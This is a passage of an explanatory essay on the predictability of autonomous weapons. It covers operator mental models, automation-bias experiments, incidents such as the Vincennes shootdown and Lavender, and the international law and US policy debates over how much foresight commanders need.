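As defenders of autonomous weapons point out, people also fail in unfamiliar situations. Scharre describes the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Its airspeed sensors froze, the autopilot disengaged, and the pilots had to take over an aircraft that was still at a safe speed and altitude. They misread its behaviour and stalled it, and it crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

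Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, accept that fatigue, overload and bias weaken human judgement. But they argue that people can notice something that matters, and stop, even when they were not looking for it. A soldier may hesitate to shoot an enemy who is bathing, while a program built to identify combatants may correctly classify him as one and detect nothing else. Their argument is philosophical and includes no error rates. A fairer comparison would test people and machines on the same unfamiliar scenes, with the same time to decide.

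Even if a machine made fewer mistakes than a person, its mistakes could be harder to foresee. Scharre cites image classifiers that labelled patterns resembling static as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. A commander can imagine what a tired sentry might mistake for a tank, but has no such intuition about the classifiers' errors. Similarly, the Go program KataGo lost to a trap that novices can easily learn to avoid.

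People's mistakes also tend to vary more from one person to the next, though this advantage shrinks when they share the same training. For example, the Army had taught Patriot crews in general to trust their system. An autonomous weapon also doesn't remove human error, since people still write its target profile and choose where to send it.

### The case for the open sea

The case for autonomous weapons is stronger in places with few people and few kinds of object, where the training data can cover a larger share of what the weapon will meet and a failure is less likely to kill a bystander. If only one sortie in 1,000 meets the untested condition, the overall failure rate in the earlier calculation is 0.13 per cent, barely above the tested rate. Scharre thinks forces could probably already use autonomous weapons lawfully in some settings without civilians, such as underwater, with sufficient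 limits on area and time.

This argument best answers the problem of civilian objects missing from the data. It answers other problems less well, because fog and salt affect sensors at sea, enemies adapt there too, and the drone boats collided on water. The F-22s failed over the Pacific, one of the emptiest places on Earth. Civilian boats can also enter a stretch of sea after the intelligence report, for instance when a storm sends fishing boats home by an unusual route.

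## How well do operators anticipate what a system will do?

Operators are often the last people who can act on a prediction, and they have the least time to make one. While the radar-hunting munition is in the air, its operator has no time to reread the specification and relies on a mental model of what the munition senses, what it is meant to attack and what it will do next. This model comes from training, manuals and past flights, and it can be wrong without anyone noticing. For example, an operator who thinks the munition attacks the nearest radar, when it actually attacks the first signal that matches its profile, may still predict most flights correctly.

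Mental models contribute to situation awareness. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) describes its three levels: perceiving what is in the surroundings, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. An operator can manage the first two and fail at the third. For example, the operator may see a transmitter on the display and know that it is a civilian weather radar, but not expect the munition to dive on it. If the software keeps learning in service, operators also need to know how its behaviour is likely to change.

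### Trusting a system and predicting it

Trust, the willingness to rely on a system, is different from the ability to predict what it will do. A passenger may trust an autopilot without being able to say when it will turn. An operator who knows that a munition dives on weather radars can predict its behaviour well and therefore does not trust it near an airport. Ideally, operators' trust is calibrated, which means it matches what the system can do. But a survey of whether operators trust a weapon does not measure whether they can foresee its next action.

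Researchers can directly measure how well operators predict a system's behaviour by pausing it, asking them what it will do next, and then letting it run. They should compare each operator's score with the score from always giving the most common answer. If a munition flies on after 95 of 100 pauses, an operator who always answers "it will fly on" scores 95 per cent without predicting any attacks. Researchers would learn more by pausing mostly when an attack is a real possibility, and by scoring attacks and non-attacks separately.

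### Displays that show reasons and forecasts

One way to improve operators' mental models is to show them more of what the software is doing. In 2014 Jessie Chen, a research psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, and her colleagues proposed a model of "agent transparency". Their definition, quoted in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022), concerns how well an interface helps an operator comprehend an agent's "intent, performance, future plans, and reasoning process". The model has three levels, which a display for the munition might present like this:

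| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goals and current or proposed actions | Turning towards signal 14 |
| 2 | Reasons | Signal 14 scores 0.86 against the target profile, and the next best signal scores 0.61 |
| 3 | Projected outcome and its uncertainty | Dive begins in 20 seconds, with a 10 per cent chance that the source is not a military radar |

At the third level, the system makes the forecast for the operator. The forecast is only as good as the software's estimate, so a munition that mistakes an unfamiliar weather radar for a military one may also display a low chance of error. The second level gives the operator some means of checking, if the system's reasons include something that can be compared with other information.

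Experiments on such displays have mostly measured how well people use a system's advice. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, for instance, 73 students chose the better of two uninhabited vehicles for each of 150 missions. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp, Chen and colleagues, 2016) examined performance, trust and workload among people who directed several unmanned vehicles.

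Studies of transparent displays report mostly favourable results. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that a more transparent display helped people accept good advice, reject bad advice and make correct decisions faster. They also trusted the system more and felt less burdened. The literature review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes similar gains in several other experiments. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), trust rose as the display showed more information, but stopped rising once it included uncertainty. However, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* cites studies in which transparency brought no benefit, or made people less accurate because they became more inclined to agree with the system.

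These experiments are good evidence that transparent displays help people use a system's advice, but only indirect evidence that they help people predict what the system will do. Someone who can spot bad advice when it appears may not be able to say what the system will do next.

### Explaining a learning agent's choices

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, directly measured how well people predict an agent's actions. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play a simple war game. Each turn, the agent had to attack one of four objects. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points if it or its allies were damaged. The 124 participants, at Oregon State University, had never taken a course in AI. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw what it did.

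After each decision, one group also saw maps highlighting the parts of the game that had most affected the agent's estimates. Another saw bars showing the points the agent expected from each option, broken down by type. A third group saw both, and a control group saw neither. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions.

Participants who saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the control group. Only eight people, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed a flaw in the agent, which predicted penalties for hitting its allies even in situations where it would not attack them.

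But the explanations did not improve predictions overall, and no group improved with practice. At four of the 14 decisions, at least 75 per cent of the control group predicted correctly without any explanation. When the agent made a counter-intuitive choice, no group did better than the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. In one such case, 77 per cent of participants were wrong, often because they expected the agent to attack a weak enemy tank threatening an ally. Instead, it attacked an enemy fort elsewhere, which was worth more points. Most of the few who predicted this had seen the bars, so explanations may have helped with some decisions. At three other decisions, people who had seen both explanations did worst and the control group did best.

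The explanations also slowed people down. Reading both added more time than the maps alone and the bars alone added combined. Participants with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together, even though the limit for most decisions was eight minutes. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute at most to decide.

These results come from non-experts predicting an agent's actions in a small game, and 14 decisions may be too few to learn from. The task was also hard because participants saw each explanation only after the agent had acted and had to apply it to a new situation. A display that showed a weapon's planned action in advance might help more. Still, Anderson and colleagues found that people can become better at describing a system without becoming better at predicting it, so a commander should not take an operator's fluent account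 of a weapon as proof that the operator can predict its actions.

### Vigilance and automation bias

An operator with a good mental model must still pay attention. Puscas reports that people cannot watch a system continuously for long, and that they become less likely to notice a problem as the system becomes more reliable. If the munition fails on 0.4 per cent of flights and an operator supervises eight flights per shift, a failure will occur about once every 31 shifts. The operator may then have only seconds to recognise it. Skills also fade with disuse, so the operator may handle the failure badly even after noticing it.

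Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, causes errors of omission, where the operator fails to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, where the operator follows a wrong recommendation. For example, an operator makes an error of commission by approving an attack on a weather radar because the display labels it a military radar.

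A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people were more likely to miss an automation failure when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Making a weapon more reliable may therefore reduce its total failures by a larger proportion than the failures its operator misses. If engineers cut failures from 4 to 1 per 1,000 flights, but operators went from missing 30 per cent of them to missing 80 per cent, uncaught failures would fall from 1.2 to 0.8 per 1,000. The change would still be worthwhile, but it would cut uncaught failures by only a third while cutting total failures by three quarters.

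### A robot's advice on whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, simulated a drone war. Participants saw eight aerial pictures, each for about two-thirds of a second. Half showed an enemy symbol and half a civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had shown. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

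| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 undergraduates | 423 people in the US, online |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72% | 65% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

Participants also reversed their decisions about firing in roughly two-thirds of the cases where the robot disagreed, even though it had told them at the start that it could make mistakes. Making the machine more humanlike made little difference. In the second experiment, participants changed 65 per cent of answers when a machine gave its opinion in a text box and 68 per cent when a humanlike robot spoke and gestured.

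Some of this deference was understandable, because participants were unsure of their own answers and nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right. But they had no evidence that the robot was any better, and those in the second experiment still rated its ability well above their own. When it agreed with them, their confidence rose by about 16 points out of 100, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

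The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military identification, so the percentages should not be applied to trained crews. They call for studies of people with relevant expertise. The conditions that encouraged deference are more likely to apply to real operations, because operators of a munition far behind enemy lines may also be unable to check its identification of a target or find out afterwards whether it was right.

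### Nine countries and a military academy

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a larger experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries in North America, Europe, Asia and Oceania, including Russia and China. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice, attributed to either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer.

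People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, the researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right or wrong, so some changes corrected a mistake. The figures therefore measure how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them.

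Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public.

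Those figures include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers analysed only the trials with wrong advice, and adjusted for differences such as practice scores, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. Both are far below the rates in the drone simulation. A likely reason is that these participants could look at the aircraft again, whereas the symbols in the drone simulation vanished and could not be rechecked.

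The result is encouraging, but it does not show that military training made the difference. The cadets had volunteered, knew more about AI, and took part three years after the public did. They were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct in practice, while the public got 52 per cent, which is close to guessing. The adjustments cover only some of these differences, and the cadets were not tired or afraid of an attack, as a real crew might be.

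Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This probably overstates their aversion to AI. With five easier rounds each, 236 cadets would have received AI advice about 520 times, and the analysis covers 516 trials. It therefore seems to include rounds in which participants were already right and kept their answer, but were counted as rejecting the advice.

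People may also say different things about AI depending on the kind of decision. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military moral dilemmas, participants often doubted that a robot adviser had any moral understanding. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Like the experiments with aircraft and drone strikes, the study examined how people respond to advice, not whether they could predict a weapon's behaviour.

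### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The data in the ship's Aegis combat system were accurate, but the crew mistook the airliner for a fighter descending to attack.

Accounts differ on why the crew misidentified the airliner. Puscas blames an overly complex display, which made the crew think the airliner was descending towards the ship, and excessive trust in Aegis, which kept them from challenging the identification. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress.

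These explanations suggest opposite lessons, since the first crew should have questioned the system more and the second less. On either account, better sensors would not have helped, because people misinterpreted the data. For example, if a display shows only an aircraft's current altitude, operators have to compare successive readings to tell whether it is climbing. People who expect an attack can easily get that wrong, and an arrow showing the trend would spare them the comparison. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made a different mistake, because they accepted a classification that was itself wrong.

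### Lavender

Automation bias also became an issue in the dispute over Lavender, a system that Israel has used in Gaza to help identify suspected militants. Lavender is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon, because people decide whether to attack. In April 2024 the magazine +972 quoted an intelligence officer who said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

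Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the early accounts of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They think the military's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had chosen to accept. It is unclear from the public evidence how long reviews usually took.

The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If analysts approved targets without checking them, training or slower procedures might help. If commanders had knowingly accepted a certain error rate, the same errors would occur even when analysts followed their instructions perfectly. Whether such approval amounts to meaningful human control is a separate question.

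### Training, interfaces and practical judgement

Training can give operators far more experience of failure than ordinary service does. In a simulator, the munition could fail on one flight in five instead of one in 250. Instructors could pause each flight, ask operators for a prediction, then show them the result immediately. This might teach operators to recognise warning signs, though 14 rounds of such feedback were not enough for the participants in the war game. Operators would also need new training after any update that changed how the munition behaves.

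Interfaces can help operators stay alert. Puscas describes proposals to have operators search for particular objects or respond to occasional prompts to check the system, but one expert she interviewed thought operators needed meaningful tasks. She also reports specialists' warning that a simple display may hide a system's complexity without reducing it.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a recommendation, or showing it only on request. Other researchers used such methods to reduce overreliance in a healthy-meal planning task. But participants in the drone simulation had already given their own answer, with as much time as they wanted, before they heard the robot's. Most still changed their answer when the robot's differed, so committing to a judgement first is not enough when people have no way to check it.

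Wood and Rebera put more weight on the people who use opaque systems. They argue that an operator can get to know such a system much as a handler gets to know an animal, by learning the cues that show what it is likely to do and when it is near its limits. They still advise against using one by default. A commander should consider an opaque system only if she would otherwise exhaust the judgement she needs for other decisions, and if neither other people nor a more predictable system can take over some of the work. The less she understands the system, the more tightly she should limit where and when it operates. If she lacks the character or experience to make that decision, her superiors should make it for her.

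This is a cautious position, and people do learn to anticipate things they cannot explain. But a handler learns by watching the same animal for years, whereas a munition flies once, its operator may never learn what it hit, and an update can change how the next one behaves. Without feedback, intuition can go badly wrong, as it did for the people who grew more confident when a robot whose answers were random agreed with them. Wood and Rebera accept that automation bias can distort a commander's decisions about what to delegate, and present judgement as one layer of protection alongside technical and institutional ones.

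Another weakness of their rule for delegating is that it would leave a commander with little judgement in reserve for a surprise late in the day, and she would be assessing her own fatigue when she was already tired. They treat judgement as a resource that runs down during the day, and argue that a commander who has delegated tasks to an opaque system should finish with almost none left, because otherwise she delegated more than she needed to.

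A military could test whether experience gives operators real insight into an opaque system. Experienced operators and novices could watch the same simulated flights of a munition, including some with unfamiliar transmitters, and predict each time the simulation paused whether the munition would dive. If experience does give real insight, the experienced operators should do better than the novices on the unfamiliar flights as well as the familiar ones.

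## How much predictability do law and policy require?

No treaty states how accurately people must be able to predict what a weapon will do. International humanitarian law (IHL) requires foresight indirectly, through its rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets out all three. Their core is also customary law, so it binds states that never joined the protocol. The rules place duties on states and people, not on machines, so someone must be able to make the necessary forecast before the weapon acts.

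### What a commander must foresee

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. The protocol also prohibits attacks with a weapon that attackers cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as it requires. A commander who launches the radar-hunting munition must therefore predict what in the search area will match its target profile. In the earlier example with two military radars, false matches made up 5 per cent of expected matches when there were five other emitters, and 69 per cent when there were 200. A launch among five other emitters is much easier to defend than one among 200, but the law sets no percentage at which an attack becomes indiscriminate.

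When in doubt, attackers must presume that a person is a civilian, and that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, is not a military objective. The munition's match threshold sets how much doubt is acceptable, so whoever chooses a threshold of 0.8 makes part of that legal judgement, perhaps years before the attack.

International judges have considered how a weapon was used as well as how it was built. In 2007 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, partly over rocket attacks on Zagreb in 1995. His forces had fired unguided Orkan rockets from near their maximum range, where they could land about a kilometre off target. The judges found that the rockets could not hit specific targets at that range, and Zagreb was full of civilians. Firing the same rockets at an isolated airfield might have been lawful.

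The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts. In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected from the information available. A commander does not break the rule merely because a forecast turns out wrong, but ignoring available information does not excuse a bad forecast.

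For an autonomous weapon, whether the expected harm is excessive can depend on what counts as one attack, and lawyers disagree about whether that is the launch or each strike that follows from it. Suppose one in ten of the places where the munition might find a radar is beside a house with ten people inside, and nobody is near the others. If a strike beside the house would kill everyone in it, the expected harm is 0.1 × 10 = 1 death per strike. A commander might consider one death acceptable for destroying an air-defence radar, but ten excessive. If each strike is a separate attack, the commander cannot rely on the average and must keep the munition away from the house or be able to call it off.

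The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets and to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. To choose between the munition and a guided missile, a commander has to predict the effects of both. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive. If the munition has no data link, nobody can call off the attack after launch, which is a reason to demand a better forecast beforehand. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so a crew with seconds to stop a missile does not have to check as much as planners with a day to prepare.

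### Legal review and weapons that change

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This assessment is called a legal review. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected uses, whereas a commander considers one attack. Reviewers might approve a munition for open desert but rule it out near airports.

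More than 170 states are parties to the protocol. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey are not, though the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. Ukraine told the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in September 2026 that some non-parties have effective review procedures while some parties have none, according to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Ukraine regards legal review as an emerging international standard.

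A legal review covers the weapon as it was when lawyers examined it. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025 on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), called for a new review of modifications that have "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. In September, delegates argued over the threshold. Mexico shared other states' concerns about the word "substantial", and the United Kingdom proposed "material" because legal reviewers already use it.

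None of these words solves the problem with learned software, because retraining a neural network can have side effects that only new tests reveal. Engineers therefore need test results before they can decide whether the change is big enough to need a legal review. A state could presume that every retraining is significant until tests show otherwise, but that would be hard to do with monthly updates.

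In *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026) call for continuous legal review of materially modified systems. They also find that the GGE's framework places few direct obligations on the companies that develop autonomous functions. This gap matters because a supplier often knows better than its customer what an update has changed.

A weapon that learns in service can change without anyone issuing a new version. Under the December draft, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. That would stop the munition from extending its own search area, but it might not stop gradual changes in which signals the munition scores highly.

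Reviewers may also struggle to decide what to review. The GGE's characterisation depends on what a combination of weapons and components can do. Sari argues in a post for EJIL: Talk! that a sensor that might feed information to an autonomous weapon could therefore need a review, even if it is not a weapon itself. He doubts that the group clearly intended this. To review such a sensor, reviewers would have to predict the behaviour of combinations that do not yet exist.

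### Reasonable predictability and dynamic diligence

Alan Schuller, a US Marine Corps lawyer, proposed in *At the Crossroads of Control* (2017) that existing law requires reasonable predictability when nobody can predict a weapon perfectly. He argued that people must never in effect hand the decision to kill to a computer, but that they can keep control through programming alone, without a human decision shortly before the strike. Under his standard, they must be able to reasonably predict that the weapon will comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), but they don't need to predict everything it will do.

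On this view, the commander needs good grounds to expect that whatever the munition hits will be a lawful target and that the civilian harm will not be excessive, but she does not need to know which radar it will hit. This fits how IHL treats other weapons, such as artillery, which commanders may use without knowing exactly where each shell will land.

However, a standard of reasonableness does not settle the hardest cases. The munition in the earlier calculation failed on 0.4 per cent of sorties overall, but on 30 per cent of those in an untested condition, such as a dust storm. A commander who knows that a storm is coming could hardly call the launch reasonable. If neither she nor the testers had any reason to suspect the weakness, her forecast would be reasonable, but the munition would fail just as often. The standard could also favour developers who test less, if they have fewer known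 faults to report as a result. Schuller's defenders can reply that a reasonable person looks for faults before relying on a weapon, but someone would still have to decide how thorough that search must be.

Peter Margulies, a law professor, puts more weight on what commanders do after a weapon enters service. His *Making Autonomous Weapons Accountable* (2017) builds on command responsibility, the doctrine that makes superiors liable for subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to act. He proposes "dynamic diligence", which would require commanders and specially trained staff to keep adjusting how people and the weapon work together, repeatedly assess its compliance with IHL, and change its operating limits as they learn. If several munitions dived on civilian transmitters in one valley, for example, the commander would have to investigate and narrow their use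 before launching more. Margulies also favours systems whose outputs people can interpret.

This handles updates and changing conditions better than a single approval does, but it depends on feedback, which is often missing after strikes deep behind enemy lines. Even good records can mislead. In the dust-storm example, the munition's record looked good until the day of the storm, so diligent monitoring would have made commanders more confident. People may also be harmed before anyone detects a fault, since the first sign of it may be an unintended engagement.

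The legal basis is disputable too. Command responsibility normally requires that a subordinate committed a crime, which a machine cannot do. Courts or lawmakers would have to extend the doctrine or base liability on the commander's own carelessness. The two proposals are compatible, because Schuller sets a condition for launching a weapon and Margulies sets duties for continuing to use it, but neither gives a numerical threshold for predictability.

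### "Anticipated", "predictable" and "adequately"

The GGE's drafts apply the general rules to autonomous weapons. The December 2025 text prohibits using such a weapon in circumstances where its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". Additional Protocol I already prohibits weapons whose effects attackers cannot limit, and the word "anticipated" makes the need for foresight explicit. But the phrase "as required by IHL" leaves the required degree of foresight to existing law, which does not specify it.

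The draft also says that states should ensure that "those responsible for their use" can adequately anticipate and control the weapons' effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. This provision concerns operational predictability, because a designer's knowledge of the software would not be enough if the commander could not foresee the effects in a particular valley.

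The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had removed an earlier clause saying that effects should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. His July 2026 draft restored those four terms in paragraph 39(c) but applied them to the weapon's operation and functioning. The draft kept, as paragraph 32, the prohibition on effects that people cannot anticipate and limit. The ICRC argued that the two provisions together put IHL's ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. Human Rights Watch (2026) also urged states to keep the four terms.

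The provisions cover different failures. A munition that dives on every matching signal functions predictably, but its effects are hard to anticipate in a city full of unfamiliar transmitters. Another weapon may use a neural network whose choice of targets nobody understands, but if it is used on a closed stretch of sea, the commander may know that only warships are there. A rule about effects could allow this weapon, while a strict rule requiring explainable functioning could prohibit it.

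By the September session the clause was paragraph 40(c), and delegates debated whether to put "adequately" or "sufficiently" before "predictable". The United Arab Emirates and others had asked what standard the clause set. Singapore, supporting France and Australia, wanted one of the qualifiers back. Australia explained that a weapon should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to ensure that its functioning and effects comply with IHL. Ukraine supported the existing clause as common sense, arguing that any responsible commander wants a reliable weapon.

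The United Kingdom asked for the word "sufficiently". It noted that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are widely used technical terms without distinct legal meanings. It took "traceable" to mean that a system's data and decision logic can be reconstructed, and wanted to drop the term because it thought "explainable" was clearer.

Without a qualifier such as "sufficiently" or "adequately", a government could read "predictable" so strictly that no weapon triggered by its surroundings would pass, or so loosely that every weapon would. Australia's explanation ties the standard to a purpose, so the same munition could be predictable enough in an area with five other emitters but not in one with 200. The drawback is that, with either word, each government would judge for itself whether its own weapon was predictable enough.

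### The report of September 2026

According to the document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September, a day before the group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Paragraph 25 contains the characterisation of autonomous weapons. In the text delegates agreed hours before adoption, paragraph 36 dealt with control and human judgement, and paragraph 37 with legal reviews.

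A week later the chair summarised the result for the committee preparing the convention's review conference. According to the machine-generated transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said the measures for a weapon's life cycle rest on a requirement that its use and anticipated effects in different circumstances can be understood. He did not mention predictability as a separate standard, but his summary was too brief to show what happened to each disputed term.

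Austria told the same meeting that the outcome fell well below its expectations. It said important paragraphs had disappeared and a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also expressed disappointment but considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

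The report creates no new legal obligations. It recommended that the review conference endorse its elements without prejudging what kind of instrument they might become. Some of its paragraphs list what states "must" do, but Turkey put on record that it reads these as reflecting each state's existing obligations. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, had already objected in March to a draft that presented its life-cycle measures as steps that "should" be taken in addition to states' legal obligations. The coalition wanted those measures to become the basis for legal rules.

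### Does existing law suffice?

The review conference of November 2026 gave the GGE a two-year mandate to develop an instrument but did not decide the instrument's legal form. JURIST reports that the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus and that opposition from the United States, Russia and others prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts the states that support such a treaty or are open to one.

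Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough. At the preparatory meeting, Russia said that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that IHL is meant to limit. Russia accepts that humans must control these weapons, but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of control. The United States prefers voluntary norms.

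A reasonable argument for this view is that words such as "excessive" and "feasible" apply to any technology, while a precise rule written for today's systems might fit later ones badly. A numerical limit on errors could also be too lax for a city and needlessly strict for the open sea. Supporters of a treaty reply that the general rules leave each military to decide how much foresight it needs, with little outside scrutiny. Austria fears that states will interpret the rules in many different ways. Nearly every government accepts that its commanders need some ability to foresee a weapon's effects, so much of the disagreement is about who decides how much they need.

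The ICRC wants specific prohibitions on top of IHL. Since 2021 it has called for states to rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants to prohibit weapons that target people, and in its August 2026 working paper it proposed a ban on those triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. It regretted that the draft no longer restricted the targets of autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships.

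These narrower rules would require less prediction. A commander can judge fairly easily whether a munition's profile describes radars or people, whereas deciding whether its effects are "sufficiently" predictable takes test data and judgement. But the rules could also prohibit some attacks that would otherwise be lawful, such as one on a combatant alone in a trench.

China would prohibit a category it calls unacceptable autonomous weapons. In a 2022 working paper to the GGE, it listed five characteristics: the weapon is lethal, acts without human intervention or control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn and expand its abilities beyond what humans expect. The fifth concerns predictability directly. If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be prohibited, the prohibition would cover very little. It would not cover the radar-hunting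 munition, because that weapon cannot learn, even if its user had no idea what it would hit. China's category of acceptable weapons could include highly autonomous ones, as long as they remain under human control and people can suspend them.

Turkey took a more permissive position shortly before the GGE adopted its report. According to the United Nations transcript, it does not read the references to control and human judgement as requiring constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also holds that a weapon may act autonomously within mission parameters that a person has authorised, including for navigation and self-protection, and that states need not share source code or training data. The first point is hard to dispute if the GGE's text is to allow any autonomous weapons. Without constant control, however, the forecast at launch matters more, because people may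 have no later chance to correct it.

### US policy under Directive 3000.09

The United States sets its own standard in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The current version, from January 2023, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". It does not require a person to approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (updated March 2026) stresses that US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

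The directive sets several conditions that amount to predictability. Tests must provide sufficient confidence that a weapon will "function as anticipated" in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt and take practicable countermeasures. The weapon must complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or seek further operator input. It must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

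The second condition is fairly easy to check for the munition, because engineers can formally verify the rules that set its time and area limits. It is much harder to show that the munition will function as anticipated against an adaptive enemy, because testers can only try countermeasures that someone has thought of.

The 2012 version required tests to "ensure" these results. In a commentary for CNAS (2023), Scharre calls the change to "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement, and notes that the limit on area was new. The softer wording is closer to what tests can show, because even 3,000 flights without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate just under 1 in 1,000. But the directive, like the GGE's drafts, does not specify an acceptable error rate or how confident officials must be.

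The directive requires a system to be tested and evaluated again if its operating state changes, for instance through machine learning (Congressional Research Service, 2023). Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

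The directive is policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Recent defence acts require reporting but do not set a standard of predictability. According to the Congressional Research Service, the act for fiscal year 2024 requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and to explain the change. The 2025 act requires annual reports until the end of 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed, and the 2026 act requires notice of any waiver. If the update that the White House ordered in June 2026 weakens the words "function as anticipated", the committees should learn of it within a month, but they would need new legislation to restore the wording.

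## What makes human control meaningful?

Suppose the radar-hunting munition has a data link and needs its operator's approval to attack. The display shows: "Military radar, 0.86. Approve?" The operator has eight seconds, no other information about the signal, and no idea whether 0.86 is a probability or a match score. The operator presses the button, as on the previous forty flights. A person is in the loop, but a device that approved every request would have produced the same result.

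People who call for "meaningful human control" want to exclude cases like this. The phrase comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British organisation that shares its name with the treaty article on legal review. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control. But in 2011 its Ministry of Defence had written that letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and that this could be legal. Article 36 pointed out that a person always sets some parameters of a mission, and argued that this alone is not enough.

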